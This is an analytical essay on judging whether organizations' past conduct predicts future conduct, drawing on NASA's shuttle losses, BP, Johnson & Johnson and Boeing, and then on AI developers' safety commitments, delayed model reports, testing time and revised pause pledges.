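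NASA had all of these documents before the accidents, and an inspector with access to internal reviews could have found the waivers and compared the briefings. Few outsiders could have read the documents, but review panels told NASA in 1985 and again in 1999 that it was wrong to treat the experimental shuttle as an operational vehicle.

#### Hindsight and the flights that landed

Investigators know which part failed, so they search the files for warnings about that part. The shuttle had thousands of other parts, and there may be equally worried memos about some that never failed. Nobody seems to have counted those memos, so no one can say how strongly such a memo predicts an accident. The board also noted that the signals were mixed at the time, because several good flights often followed a bad one.

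*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the Rogers Commission considered the accident predictable, but the commission made that judgment in hindsight. It is fairer to judge the organization by the rules it had at the time for when to stop. By that test the O-ring warnings still look serious, since Mulloy himself had imposed the launch constraint six months before the accident. The case against the foam decisions is weaker, but managers departed from their own practice when they declined to call the October 2002 foam loss an anomaly.

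The other difficulty is that NASA followed much the same process on many flights that landed safely. The shuttle flew 113 times up to and including Columbia's last mission, and 111 of those flights returned safely. Anyone who predicted from these signs that the next launch would end in disaster would nearly always have been wrong.

The successes are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successful launches in a row would still be 38%. NASA's record before Challenger was therefore consistent with a risk that few people would accept for a crew.

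The signs are much better for predicting conduct than for predicting accidents. Someone who had read the O-ring files in late 1985 could reasonably have predicted that NASA would launch again with the problem unsolved, because it had already done so several times, but could not have said which flight would fail. Each of those earlier flights belongs in the record as a time when NASA set aside its own reason to stop, even though the crew landed safely.

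## Checking whether the organization has changed: BP, Johnson & Johnson and Boeing

An old episode helps a forecast only while its causes remain. NASA let its reforms lapse, so its conduct in 1986 was still a fair guide to its conduct in 2003. Other organizations change permanently, and some behave well once and then get worse. BP, Johnson & Johnson and Boeing each had a famous episode and a second one years later, so we can compare the two to check what carried over.

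### BP: from a refinery to an oil well

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an outside review. BP set up and paid for a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state.

*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and it took its falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were also safe from explosions.

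Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 2% yearly chance of an explosion. New handrails and stricter driving rules cut the injuries to 10, while postponed inspections raise the chance of an explosion to 4%. Managers who watch only injuries will think the refinery is getting safer, even though an explosion is now twice as likely. There is still an 82% chance that the next five years will pass without one. For the same reason, Cohn and Wardlaw's study of debt and workplace injuries is only indirect evidence about disasters.

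BP collected some figures on process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they meant. It also combined the figures as they moved up the company, so the formal reports to the head of refining no longer showed how each refinery was doing. Auditors kept finding the same faults, especially overdue equipment inspections. Baker and colleagues concluded that BP could have spotted many of the problems from earlier accidents, including those at its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. They did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money.

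The Independent reported that BP had agreed to adopt all ten of the panel's recommendations, including five years of checks by an independent monitor. BP replaced its chief executive in 2007. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that BP had already committed a lot of money and staff but would not predict that the effort would last. They warned BP not to let safety slip when refining profits fell, managers changed or the company merged with another.

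The first good test of the reforms came in October 2009, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, returned to Texas City and proposed a record fine of $87 million. Most of the fine was for hazards that OSHA said BP had promised to fix after the explosion and had not. BP said it had kept to its agreement. In August 2010 it paid $50.6 million to settle the part of the case about those hazards.

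By then BP had suffered a worse disaster. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. The presidential commission that investigated found that the well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. Many of the decisions that added to the danger also saved time, but the commission did not establish that anyone made them for that reason.

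Hours before the blowout, the crew had lowered the pressure in the well to check that the cement at the bottom was keeping oil and gas out. Pressure in the drill pipe kept rising afterward, which meant the well was leaking. The crew and BP's representatives on the rig accepted a mistaken explanation and relied on a second pipe that showed no pressure. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss a day of work.

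#### What carried over

To some extent, BP made the same mistake at Texas City and Macondo. Both workplaces had good injury figures that were nearly useless as a measure of the danger. The new chief executive, Tony Hayward, had previously run the division that drilled for oil, so his promotion brought no outsider's view of it.

The differences are also large. The Baker panel had examined American refineries, and a different BP division was drilling the well. Transocean's crew ran the rig, and another contractor, Halliburton, supplied the cement. BP's own investigators stressed that mistakes by several companies had combined to cause the accident. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

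Macondo is therefore weak evidence on whether BP's refinery reforms worked, and the OSHA inspection is much better evidence. A forecaster in early 2010 had good reason to doubt that BP had finished fixing the problems at Texas City. She also had some reason to worry about BP's wells, because the same board and senior executives decided what to measure and reward across the company. But she would have needed evidence from the drilling division to make a confident forecast about them.

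### Johnson & Johnson: a good record that expired

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, whose McNeil unit made Tylenol, recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost it more than $100 million. It brought the product back in sealed packages, and within a year or so Tylenol had recovered most of its lost sales. Business schools have taught the recall as a model of responsible conduct ever since.

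The Tylenol recall was less of a test of Johnson & Johnson than its fame suggests. Investigators believed that the poisoner had tampered with the bottles after they left the factory, so the company could recall them without admitting fault. The deaths were front-page news, the authorities had told people not to take the capsules, and shops were already clearing their shelves. Within weeks, Tylenol's market share fell from more than a third to less than a tenth. Most of the stock had become unsaleable, and a company that cared only about the brand could well have made the same decision.

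The company first recalled only the affected batches, and extended the recall to the whole country several days later. Its defenders can fairly point out that, by its leaders' account, it did so against the advice of federal officials, who feared that a national recall would encourage imitators. A more timid company might have used that advice as an excuse to wait.

In 1982, Johnson & Johnson faced a harder decision about whether to keep selling capsules, which people could open and poison much more easily than tablets. It kept them and relied on the new seals. After another woman died from a poisoned capsule in February 1986, it stopped selling non-prescription capsules altogether. The seals may have seemed sufficient until then, but stopping meant giving up a product that customers still wanted.

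#### McNeil in 2009 and 2010

Between late 2009 and early 2010 McNeil recalled tens of millions of packages of Tylenol and other medicines because a chemical used on wooden pallets had given them a musty smell. According to the Food and Drug Administration, customers had begun complaining in 2008 and McNeil took about a year to tell the agency. In April 2010 McNeil recalled more than 40 liquid medicines for infants and children and closed the Pennsylvania factory that made them. In 2015 it pleaded guilty to a federal charge over medicines contaminated with metal particles and paid $25 million.

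Another episode from this period is better evidence of its choices. In late 2008 McNeil found that some packets of Motrin, another painkiller, might not dissolve properly, and in November it reported this to the FDA. It hired a contractor whose staff bought the packets from shops in 2009, instead of announcing a recall. The staff were told to act like ordinary customers and not to mention a recall. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, William Weldon, told Congress in 2010 that McNeil should have handled the matter differently.

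There were only tens of thousands of faulty packets, so an open recall would have cost very little compared with the 1982 recall. Failing such an easy test is strong evidence against a company. McNeil also expected the public not to find out, whereas in 1982 the whole country was watching and the company got credit for what it did.

By 2009 the leadership and structure behind Johnson & Johnson's 1982 decision to recall Tylenol had changed. James Burke, the chief executive who led the recall, had retired twenty years earlier. In 2006 the company bought Pfizer's consumer business for $16.6 billion and moved McNeil from its pharmaceutical group into the enlarged consumer group. Former employees told *Fortune* in 2010 that cost cuts followed and that experienced quality staff left. Their accounts do not prove that the cuts caused the faults, but anyone relying on the Tylenol recall to predict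 the company's behavior had good reason to reassess it after 2006.

The two episodes also tested different things. The first was a response to an attack from outside, and the second concerned the daily work of keeping a factory clean and investigating complaints. A company might have handled the first well and the second badly without having changed.

### Boeing: reforms in one place, failure in another

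Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it wrong data. The Democratic staff of the US House Transportation Committee published a report on the aircraft in September 2020.

According to the report, Boeing was under strong pressure to respond quickly after Airbus launched a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the new plane without simulator training, which is expensive. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required that training. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff discussed how calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training, and agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing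 system.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about this. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had experienced undue pressure.

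The committee also heard that Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant in Renton, Washington, had written to the head of the 737 program in June 2018. Boeing was raising production to 52 planes a month, work was falling behind, and staff were exhausted. Pierson recommended stopping the line until they caught up, but Boeing kept it running.

Boeing made substantial changes after the crashes. Its board set up a permanent safety committee, the company created a new safety organization, and engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each aircraft program. A new chief executive, David Calhoun, took over in January 2020, but he had sat on the board since 2009. In January 2021 Boeing accepted a deferred prosecution agreement over a charge that it had deceived the FAA, and promised to improve its compliance program.

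On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Renton had opened the plug in September 2023 to allow a repair and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

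#### Was it the same problem?

The door plug failure seemed at first to have little to do with MCAS, because it began on the factory floor rather than in design and certification. The safety board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and criticized the FAA's oversight. Workers told investigators they had felt pressured to work too fast, but the board did not conclude that haste had caused the missing bolts.

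Pierson's warning is a much better match because it concerned the same factory and the same kind of work. A forecaster who had recorded the whole MAX affair as "bad software" would have thought the engineering reforms addressed it. With a separate sheet for each episode, the forecaster would have seen that Boeing had not acted on the proposal to stop the line, and would have asked what had changed at Renton.

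An expert panel set up at Congress's request had nearly finished a review of Boeing when the door plug came off, so hindsight is less likely to have influenced its findings. It reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other staff saw the company's safety culture differently, and that even with the new structure in place, employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

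In May 2024 the Justice Department told a court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to enforce its compliance program. Boeing said it had honored the agreement. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 under a new agreement that required Boeing to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

#### Where Boeing stands in 2026

After the blowout the FAA limited 737 production to 38 planes a month, and it has since eased its restrictions in stages. In July 2026, after an eight-month review of how Boeing builds and checks its planes, it again let the company certify new 737 MAXs and 787s as fit to fly, according to Walsh (2026), in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that the agency approved the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, in October.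 A new 737 line cleared a regulatory hurdle in November, but Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it can deliver planes from that line and speed up production, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

These decisions are better evidence than Boeing's own announcements, because the FAA has inspectors in the factories and could have refused. But they still depend on the judgment of the FAA, whose earlier oversight both the House committee and the safety board faulted.

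Boeing's slower pace is harder to interpret because it could reflect new restraint or a shortage of wings, which would slow even a reckless manufacturer. CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* reports that the current chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, is cautious about going from 47 planes a month to 52. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that output has taken longer to settle at 47 because the company could not make wings fast enough.

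Most of Boeing's good conduct since 2024 also came under close supervision, which often improves behavior only while it lasts. Boeing's conduct now that it again certifies its own planes is therefore more useful to a forecaster than its conduct while the FAA was checking each one.

### The official rules for weighing past misconduct

American prosecutors have to decide how much an old offense should count against a company, and they have written rules for it. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, part of its handbook for prosecutors, says that past misconduct can show what a company's culture encouraged or tolerated. It lists ten factors. Those most useful to a forecaster are these:

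- Prosecutors should generally give less weight to criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the conduct under investigation, and to civil or regulatory cases that ended more than five years before.
- They should give the most weight to recent American criminal cases and to conduct by the same people or under the same management.
- An earlier offense counts for more if it was similar or had the same root cause.
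- Offenses by a distant part of the company count for less, particularly if the two parts share neither managers nor compliance staff.
- When a company has bought the offender, the offense should count for very little if the buyer has brought the business into a good compliance program and fixed the problem and its root causes.

Prosecutors also compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with similar firms, in effect starting from a base rate. They consider whether the company committed the new offense while on probation or under a monitor.

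This text dates from May 2024 and was still in the handbook in late July 2026. Two newer documents could be mistaken for replacements. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced a single enforcement policy for all corporate crime except antitrust cases. It mainly sets out how companies can avoid prosecution by reporting their own offenses, cooperating and repairing the damage. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), a company can lose the guarantee of avoiding prosecution if it had a criminal case in the previous five years, or an earlier one for similar misconduct. The policy no longer counts the involvement of senior executives as an aggravating circumstance, but under the handbook prosecutors are still supposed to look at the role of senior managers in past offenses.

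On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on companies that develop or use AI, which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". According to Robinson (2026), the guidance supplements the handbook's section on compliance programs. The handbook covers past misconduct in a separate section, so the May 2024 rules are still the ones to use for weighing a record.

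A forecaster should borrow these rules with care, because prosecutors also want to be fair and to encourage good behavior. They give no weight to the offenses of an acquired business if the buyer found and reported them and met the policy's other conditions. That rewards honesty but does not mean the business has become safe. The ten-year and five-year limits are round numbers, and the handbook cites no data for them.

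Sentencing rules go further in separating divisions. Justia's *Determining the Fine* reproduces a note under which a court considers only a division's own history if the division has its own management and accounts and a high degree of autonomy. A court could reasonably refuse to punish a drilling division for a refinery's offenses, but someone predicting the drilling division's behavior should still ask whether head office sets the budgets and targets for both.

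### When to discount a record

Prosecutors apply the rules to misconduct, but good conduct loses relevance for the same reasons. By 2009, the Tylenol recall was 27 years old, the people who ordered it had left, and it involved a different kind of problem. If it had been an offense, prosecutors following the handbook would have given it little weight. The table compares all three cases on the same questions.

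| Question | BP, 2005 to 2010 | Johnson & Johnson, 1982 to 2009 | Boeing, 2018–19 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How old was the record? | 5 years | 27 years | About 5 years |
| Were the same people in charge? | New chief executive, promoted from within | No | New chief executive, a director since 2009 |
| Was it the same part of the company? | No, refining and then drilling | Yes, but reorganized | Yes, and the same factory for the 2018 warning |
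| Was it the same kind of problem? | Partly, a focus on injuries instead of major hazards | No, outside tampering and then factory quality | Not for MCAS, but yes for the 2018 warning |
| How far should the first episode count? | Moderately | Hardly at all | Heavily for the warning, less for MCAS |

An episode's age matters mainly because the organization is more likely to have changed in other ways since. A five-year-old episode deserves little weight if the company has since sold the business involved, but a fifteen-year-old one can still be useful if the same managers run the same factory with the same targets. A new chief executive alone is a poor reason to discard a record, since the banks that kept their chief executives repeated their losses no more than those that replaced them.

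When an organization has acquired another company, a forecaster has to consider both companies' records. The Texas City refinery belonged to another oil company, Amoco, until the end of 1998, and Baker and colleagues thought that some of the refineries' problems dated from before BP owned them. But BP had owned Texas City for six years by the time of the explosion, long enough for the problems to count as part of its own record. Boeing bought Spirit AeroSystems, which makes the 737's fuselage, in December 2025, so any forecast about Boeing should now take Spirit's record on quality into account.

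A forecaster can roughly calculate the discount. In the earlier example, a similar past episode raised her estimate for a company from 40% to 50%. She then learns of reforms and thinks there is a 30% chance that they have removed the cause. Her estimate should return to 40% if they have and stay at 50% if they haven't, so her forecast is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 50%, or 47%. If she thought there was an 80% chance that the reforms had removed the cause, her forecast would be 42%.

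Even if a forecaster is certain that the old cause is gone, her forecast should only return to the average for such companies. To go lower, she needs evidence that this company has become better than its peers. The same calculation applies to good conduct. If the Tylenol recall had once justified lowering a forecast from 40% to 30%, and there was only a one-in-ten chance that whatever produced that conduct had survived until 2009, the forecast for 2009 should have been 39%.

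### Telling real reform from announced reform

Nearly every company announces reforms after a fatal accident, so the announcement is almost no evidence that the company has changed. Prosecutors avoid relying on it by judging a compliance program both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges, as the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) explains. A forecaster can likewise write down who could stop a dangerous decision at the time of the accident and who could stop one now.

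Under the December 2026 guidance on AI, prosecutors ask whether a program has enough resources and power and whether it works in practice. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, under the guidance, technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not prove that a program is effective. Companies can get credit for detecting misconduct early enough to correct and report it. A sudden rise in reported problems after a reform may be a good sign, since staff may have started reporting what they used to hide.

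| | Announced reform | Better evidence of change |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | The company promises more money for safety | It has cleared its overdue inspections, and it protects the money when profits fall |
| Powers | The board creates a safety committee | Someone outside production can stop the work, and has done so when it was expensive |
| People | The company appoints a new chief executive or head of safety | Experienced inspectors and plant managers stay, and their pay and promotion do not depend on output |
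| Measures | Injuries fall | Serious leaks, repeated audit findings and unrecorded work fall, and an outsider has checked the figures |

BP did well on the left side of this table in 2007. It had announced more spending and hiring, and its board had accepted a monitor. The evidence on the right side was worse, because OSHA's inspectors still found old hazards two years later. Large sums can also be spent on the wrong things. Baker and colleagues found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and that some employees were working so much overtime that it could have made accidents more likely.

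The use of a power is the hardest of these signs to fake. If a safety officer has the right to stop production but has not used it in three years, either nothing went wrong or the officer cannot use it in practice, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. One expensive stoppage that the chief executive did not reverse would remove most of the doubt. It would be informative if Boeing held production at 47 planes a month because defects were rising, even though it had enough wings to build more.

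## AI developers' promises and tests under competition

AI developers release new models every few months, usually with a rival close behind, so competition often tests their written safety promises. Three groups have scored the developers, each measuring something different.

### What the ratings measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and report the models' capabilities and limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed 76% of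 the time, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 37%, and Apple scored 13%. Wang and colleagues also list Adobe at 37%, but their averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

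The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

All 16 companies kept their promise to describe what their models could do, but such descriptions are also advertising, so keeping the promise is almost no evidence of character. The 92% average for labeling AI-made audio and images is not much better evidence, because many of the companies make neither and passed automatically.

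These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may protect its model weights well but not disclose how, because the details would help a thief. The scores also don't show whether a promise was hard to keep. Google had the third-best score, but three months after the scoring period ended, it released its most capable model without the report it had promised.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI examined how much the companies had promised. They scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Among the developers not in the table below, G42 scored 24% (SaferAI had helped it write its framework), Microsoft and Amazon 18%, Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that copied its peers' best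 practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are at least partly a matter of choice.

Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" in their commitments on pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise worded that way, so it will appear to have kept the promise whatever it does.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. This is a reason to take the ranking more seriously than the grades.

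| Developer | 2023 promises met, judging by its own disclosures (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of its framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice in 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The companies rank in nearly the same order in every column, which is some reason to expect more care from Anthropic and OpenAI than from xAI. But the raters read many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent raters would be. None of them tried to isolate what a company does when a promise becomes hard to keep, so a forecaster needs to look at individual episodes to learn that.

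### Late reports, short tests and missing computing power

The table puts five episodes on the record sheet used earlier for the coach company.

| What to record | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | OpenAI, testing time (2025) | OpenAI, Superalignment (2023–24) | xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Meta, Llama 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pressure | Rivals were launching strong models | The same | Products needed the same chips | Rivals were launching strong models | The same |
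| Cost of the safe choice | A short delay, or faster paperwork | Weeks of delay for each model | A fifth of its mid-2023 computing power | A short delay | Almost nothing |
| The promise | To report on significant new models | To test before release, for no set time | 20% of that computing power, over four years | To share test results | To publish a model card, with few set contents |
| What it did | Published the card three weeks late | Reportedly gave some testers days instead of months | Reportedly refused the team's requests, then dissolved it | Published the card six weeks late | Published a card on time, without scores for the gravest risks |
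| Who could see it | Anyone | Staff and testers, until some talked | Staff, until some talked | Anyone | Anyone |
| What else could explain it | Google called the release experimental | Automated tests are faster | The four years had barely begun | The framework was still a draft | Meta may have thought the model too weak to be dangerous |

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days let anyone use it for free. The company published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. Google said that it had done its safety tests and had planned to publish the card when the model left its experimental stage. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

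If Google had already done the tests, it could have written them up for very little money, so the delay is stronger evidence than an on-time report would have been. The episode is good reason to expect Google to report late when rivals are close. It is weak evidence that Google would release a model that had failed its tests, because that is a different act with much higher stakes.

OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that this was not a frontier model. Both companies decided that their promise did not cover the release. A forecaster should expect this to happen again, because it is easier to defend than openly breaking a promise. The record should also include Anthropic's publication of a system card on the day it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although that promise was easy to keep.

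#### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test models for dangerous abilities. They had had about six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023. A few days after the report, OpenAI announced a new version of its safety framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep pace, though experts would still examine some models in depth.

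The company could have shortened testing because it had automated its tests or because it was in a hurry. OpenAI had never promised a minimum testing period, so this was not a breach. To distinguish between the two explanations, an outsider would want to know whether the testers had the final version of the model and whether a serious finding in the last week would have delayed the launch.

The later evidence is mixed. Two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks. But OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, so the tests were incomplete while an unsafe model could have done damage there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November 2026 it began letting four outside groups, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, work inside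 the company. This is a real change since 2025 and a reason to give the older reports somewhat less weight. As with Boeing, though, good conduct under inspection may not last.

#### The fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders resigned, and one of them wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its work to other groups. Fortune magazine then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never come close to getting its share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

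OpenAI closed the team in the first year, which makes it hard to believe that the company had simply scheduled most of the computing power for later. It could have argued that it had three years left to deliver. The promise was also getting easier to keep, because it was based only on the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's total doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5% of the total by mid-2026.

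This episode is more than two years old, and the people in charge of safety have changed. It still deserves more weight than the late reports, because it is the closest precedent for the developers' stated plan to turn large amounts of AI labor over to safety work in crunch time. Cotra guessed that competition would stop them. When safety work and the commercial business needed the same chips, OpenAI favored the commercial business. It did so despite having promised a specific share, 20%, though it had not said how it would measure that share or when the team would get it.

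#### xAI and Meta

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 with specific limits on dangerous abilities. It released Grok 4 in July with no model card. On tests of hacking ability, as Stelling and colleagues point out, Grok 4 exceeded the limits in the draft. In August xAI published its final framework, and those limits were gone. The company had also replaced "would" with "may" throughout, and had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

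Meta's Llama 4 is the weakest of the five cases. Meta published a model card with the release and described its checks for weapons and cyberattacks, but it gave conclusions instead of scores. It had promised little more than that. A forecaster mainly learns that Meta did no more than it had to while it was behind its rivals.

### What Anthropic promised and what it removed

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections required at each. If a model reached a level before the required protections were in place, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time.

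Anthropic's promise to stop always had exceptions, and at the end of 2025 it depended partly on what rivals did. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By May 2025 the exception was much wider. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk.

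Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest protections are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay depend on where its rivals stand and concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

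- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will match their protections, and delay if it has to.
- If a careless rival is close behind or ahead, it makes no promise to delay.

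Anthropic has promised least for situations in which several developers are at nearly the same level and at least one is less careful than the others, which is probably what crunch time would involve.

Anthropic must now also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, let outsiders review it. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also sets public safety goals and will report whether it meets them, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

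Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Four more versions followed, on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has its appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The Future of Life Institute was still urging the company that month to restore the old pledge. Outsiders will find it hard to keep up with five versions in under five months, although Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing what it changed.

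### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier, in April 2025. It announced that it "may adjust [its] requirements" if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

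Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The conditions are better than nothing, and the public disclosure requirement is the most useful because outsiders can check it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other three. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject.

The other large developers also measure themselves against their rivals. In September 2025 Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify a release on the grounds that it would add little to the risk competitors were already causing. It also made one of its danger thresholds vaguer. The original version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of AI "substantially" speeding up AI research, and the new version has no figure. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model can fall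 outside the threshold if a rival releases an equally dangerous one first.

Such clauses can make promises much less reliable. Suppose five developers each have a 90% chance of keeping a safeguard, regardless of what the others do. If each will instead keep it only as long as all the others do, the chance that they keep it falls to 59% (0.9⁵), because all five drop it if any one does. If one of the five had only a 50% chance of keeping it when acting independently, the figure is 33%, so every developer is less likely to keep the safeguard than the least careful one would have been alone.

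### Broken promises or honest revisions?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies that had promised to release models only with suitable protections now planned to release them even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every developer's safety promises worthless.

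The critics have a good argument. A promise to stop matters only when the company has a strong incentive to continue, and competition was predictable in 2023. If competition is enough reason to withdraw the promise, the promise never did much to change what the company would do. Staff may also have joined, and legislators may have held off on regulation, partly because they believed it.

The companies' argument also has some merit. Suppose two equally advanced developers each cause a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the careful one stops. This makes the world safer if the other carries on as before. But the careful developer may have been producing safety research that its rival used, or arguing for regulation with the authority that only a leading company has. If losing that influence raises the rival's risk from 5% to 11%, stopping has made things worse. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks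 before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also argued that a developer which holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

The disagreement depends on how much good a careful developer does by staying at the front, and on whether others would follow if it stopped. There is little direct evidence on either point. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer stops and others carry on with weak protections, "has not yet arisen". Every company in a race also has an incentive to believe that it is the careful one. The argument for staying at the front is weaker for the leader, because a leader that slows down may slow the whole race. Anthropic accepts this in principle, since it still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead.

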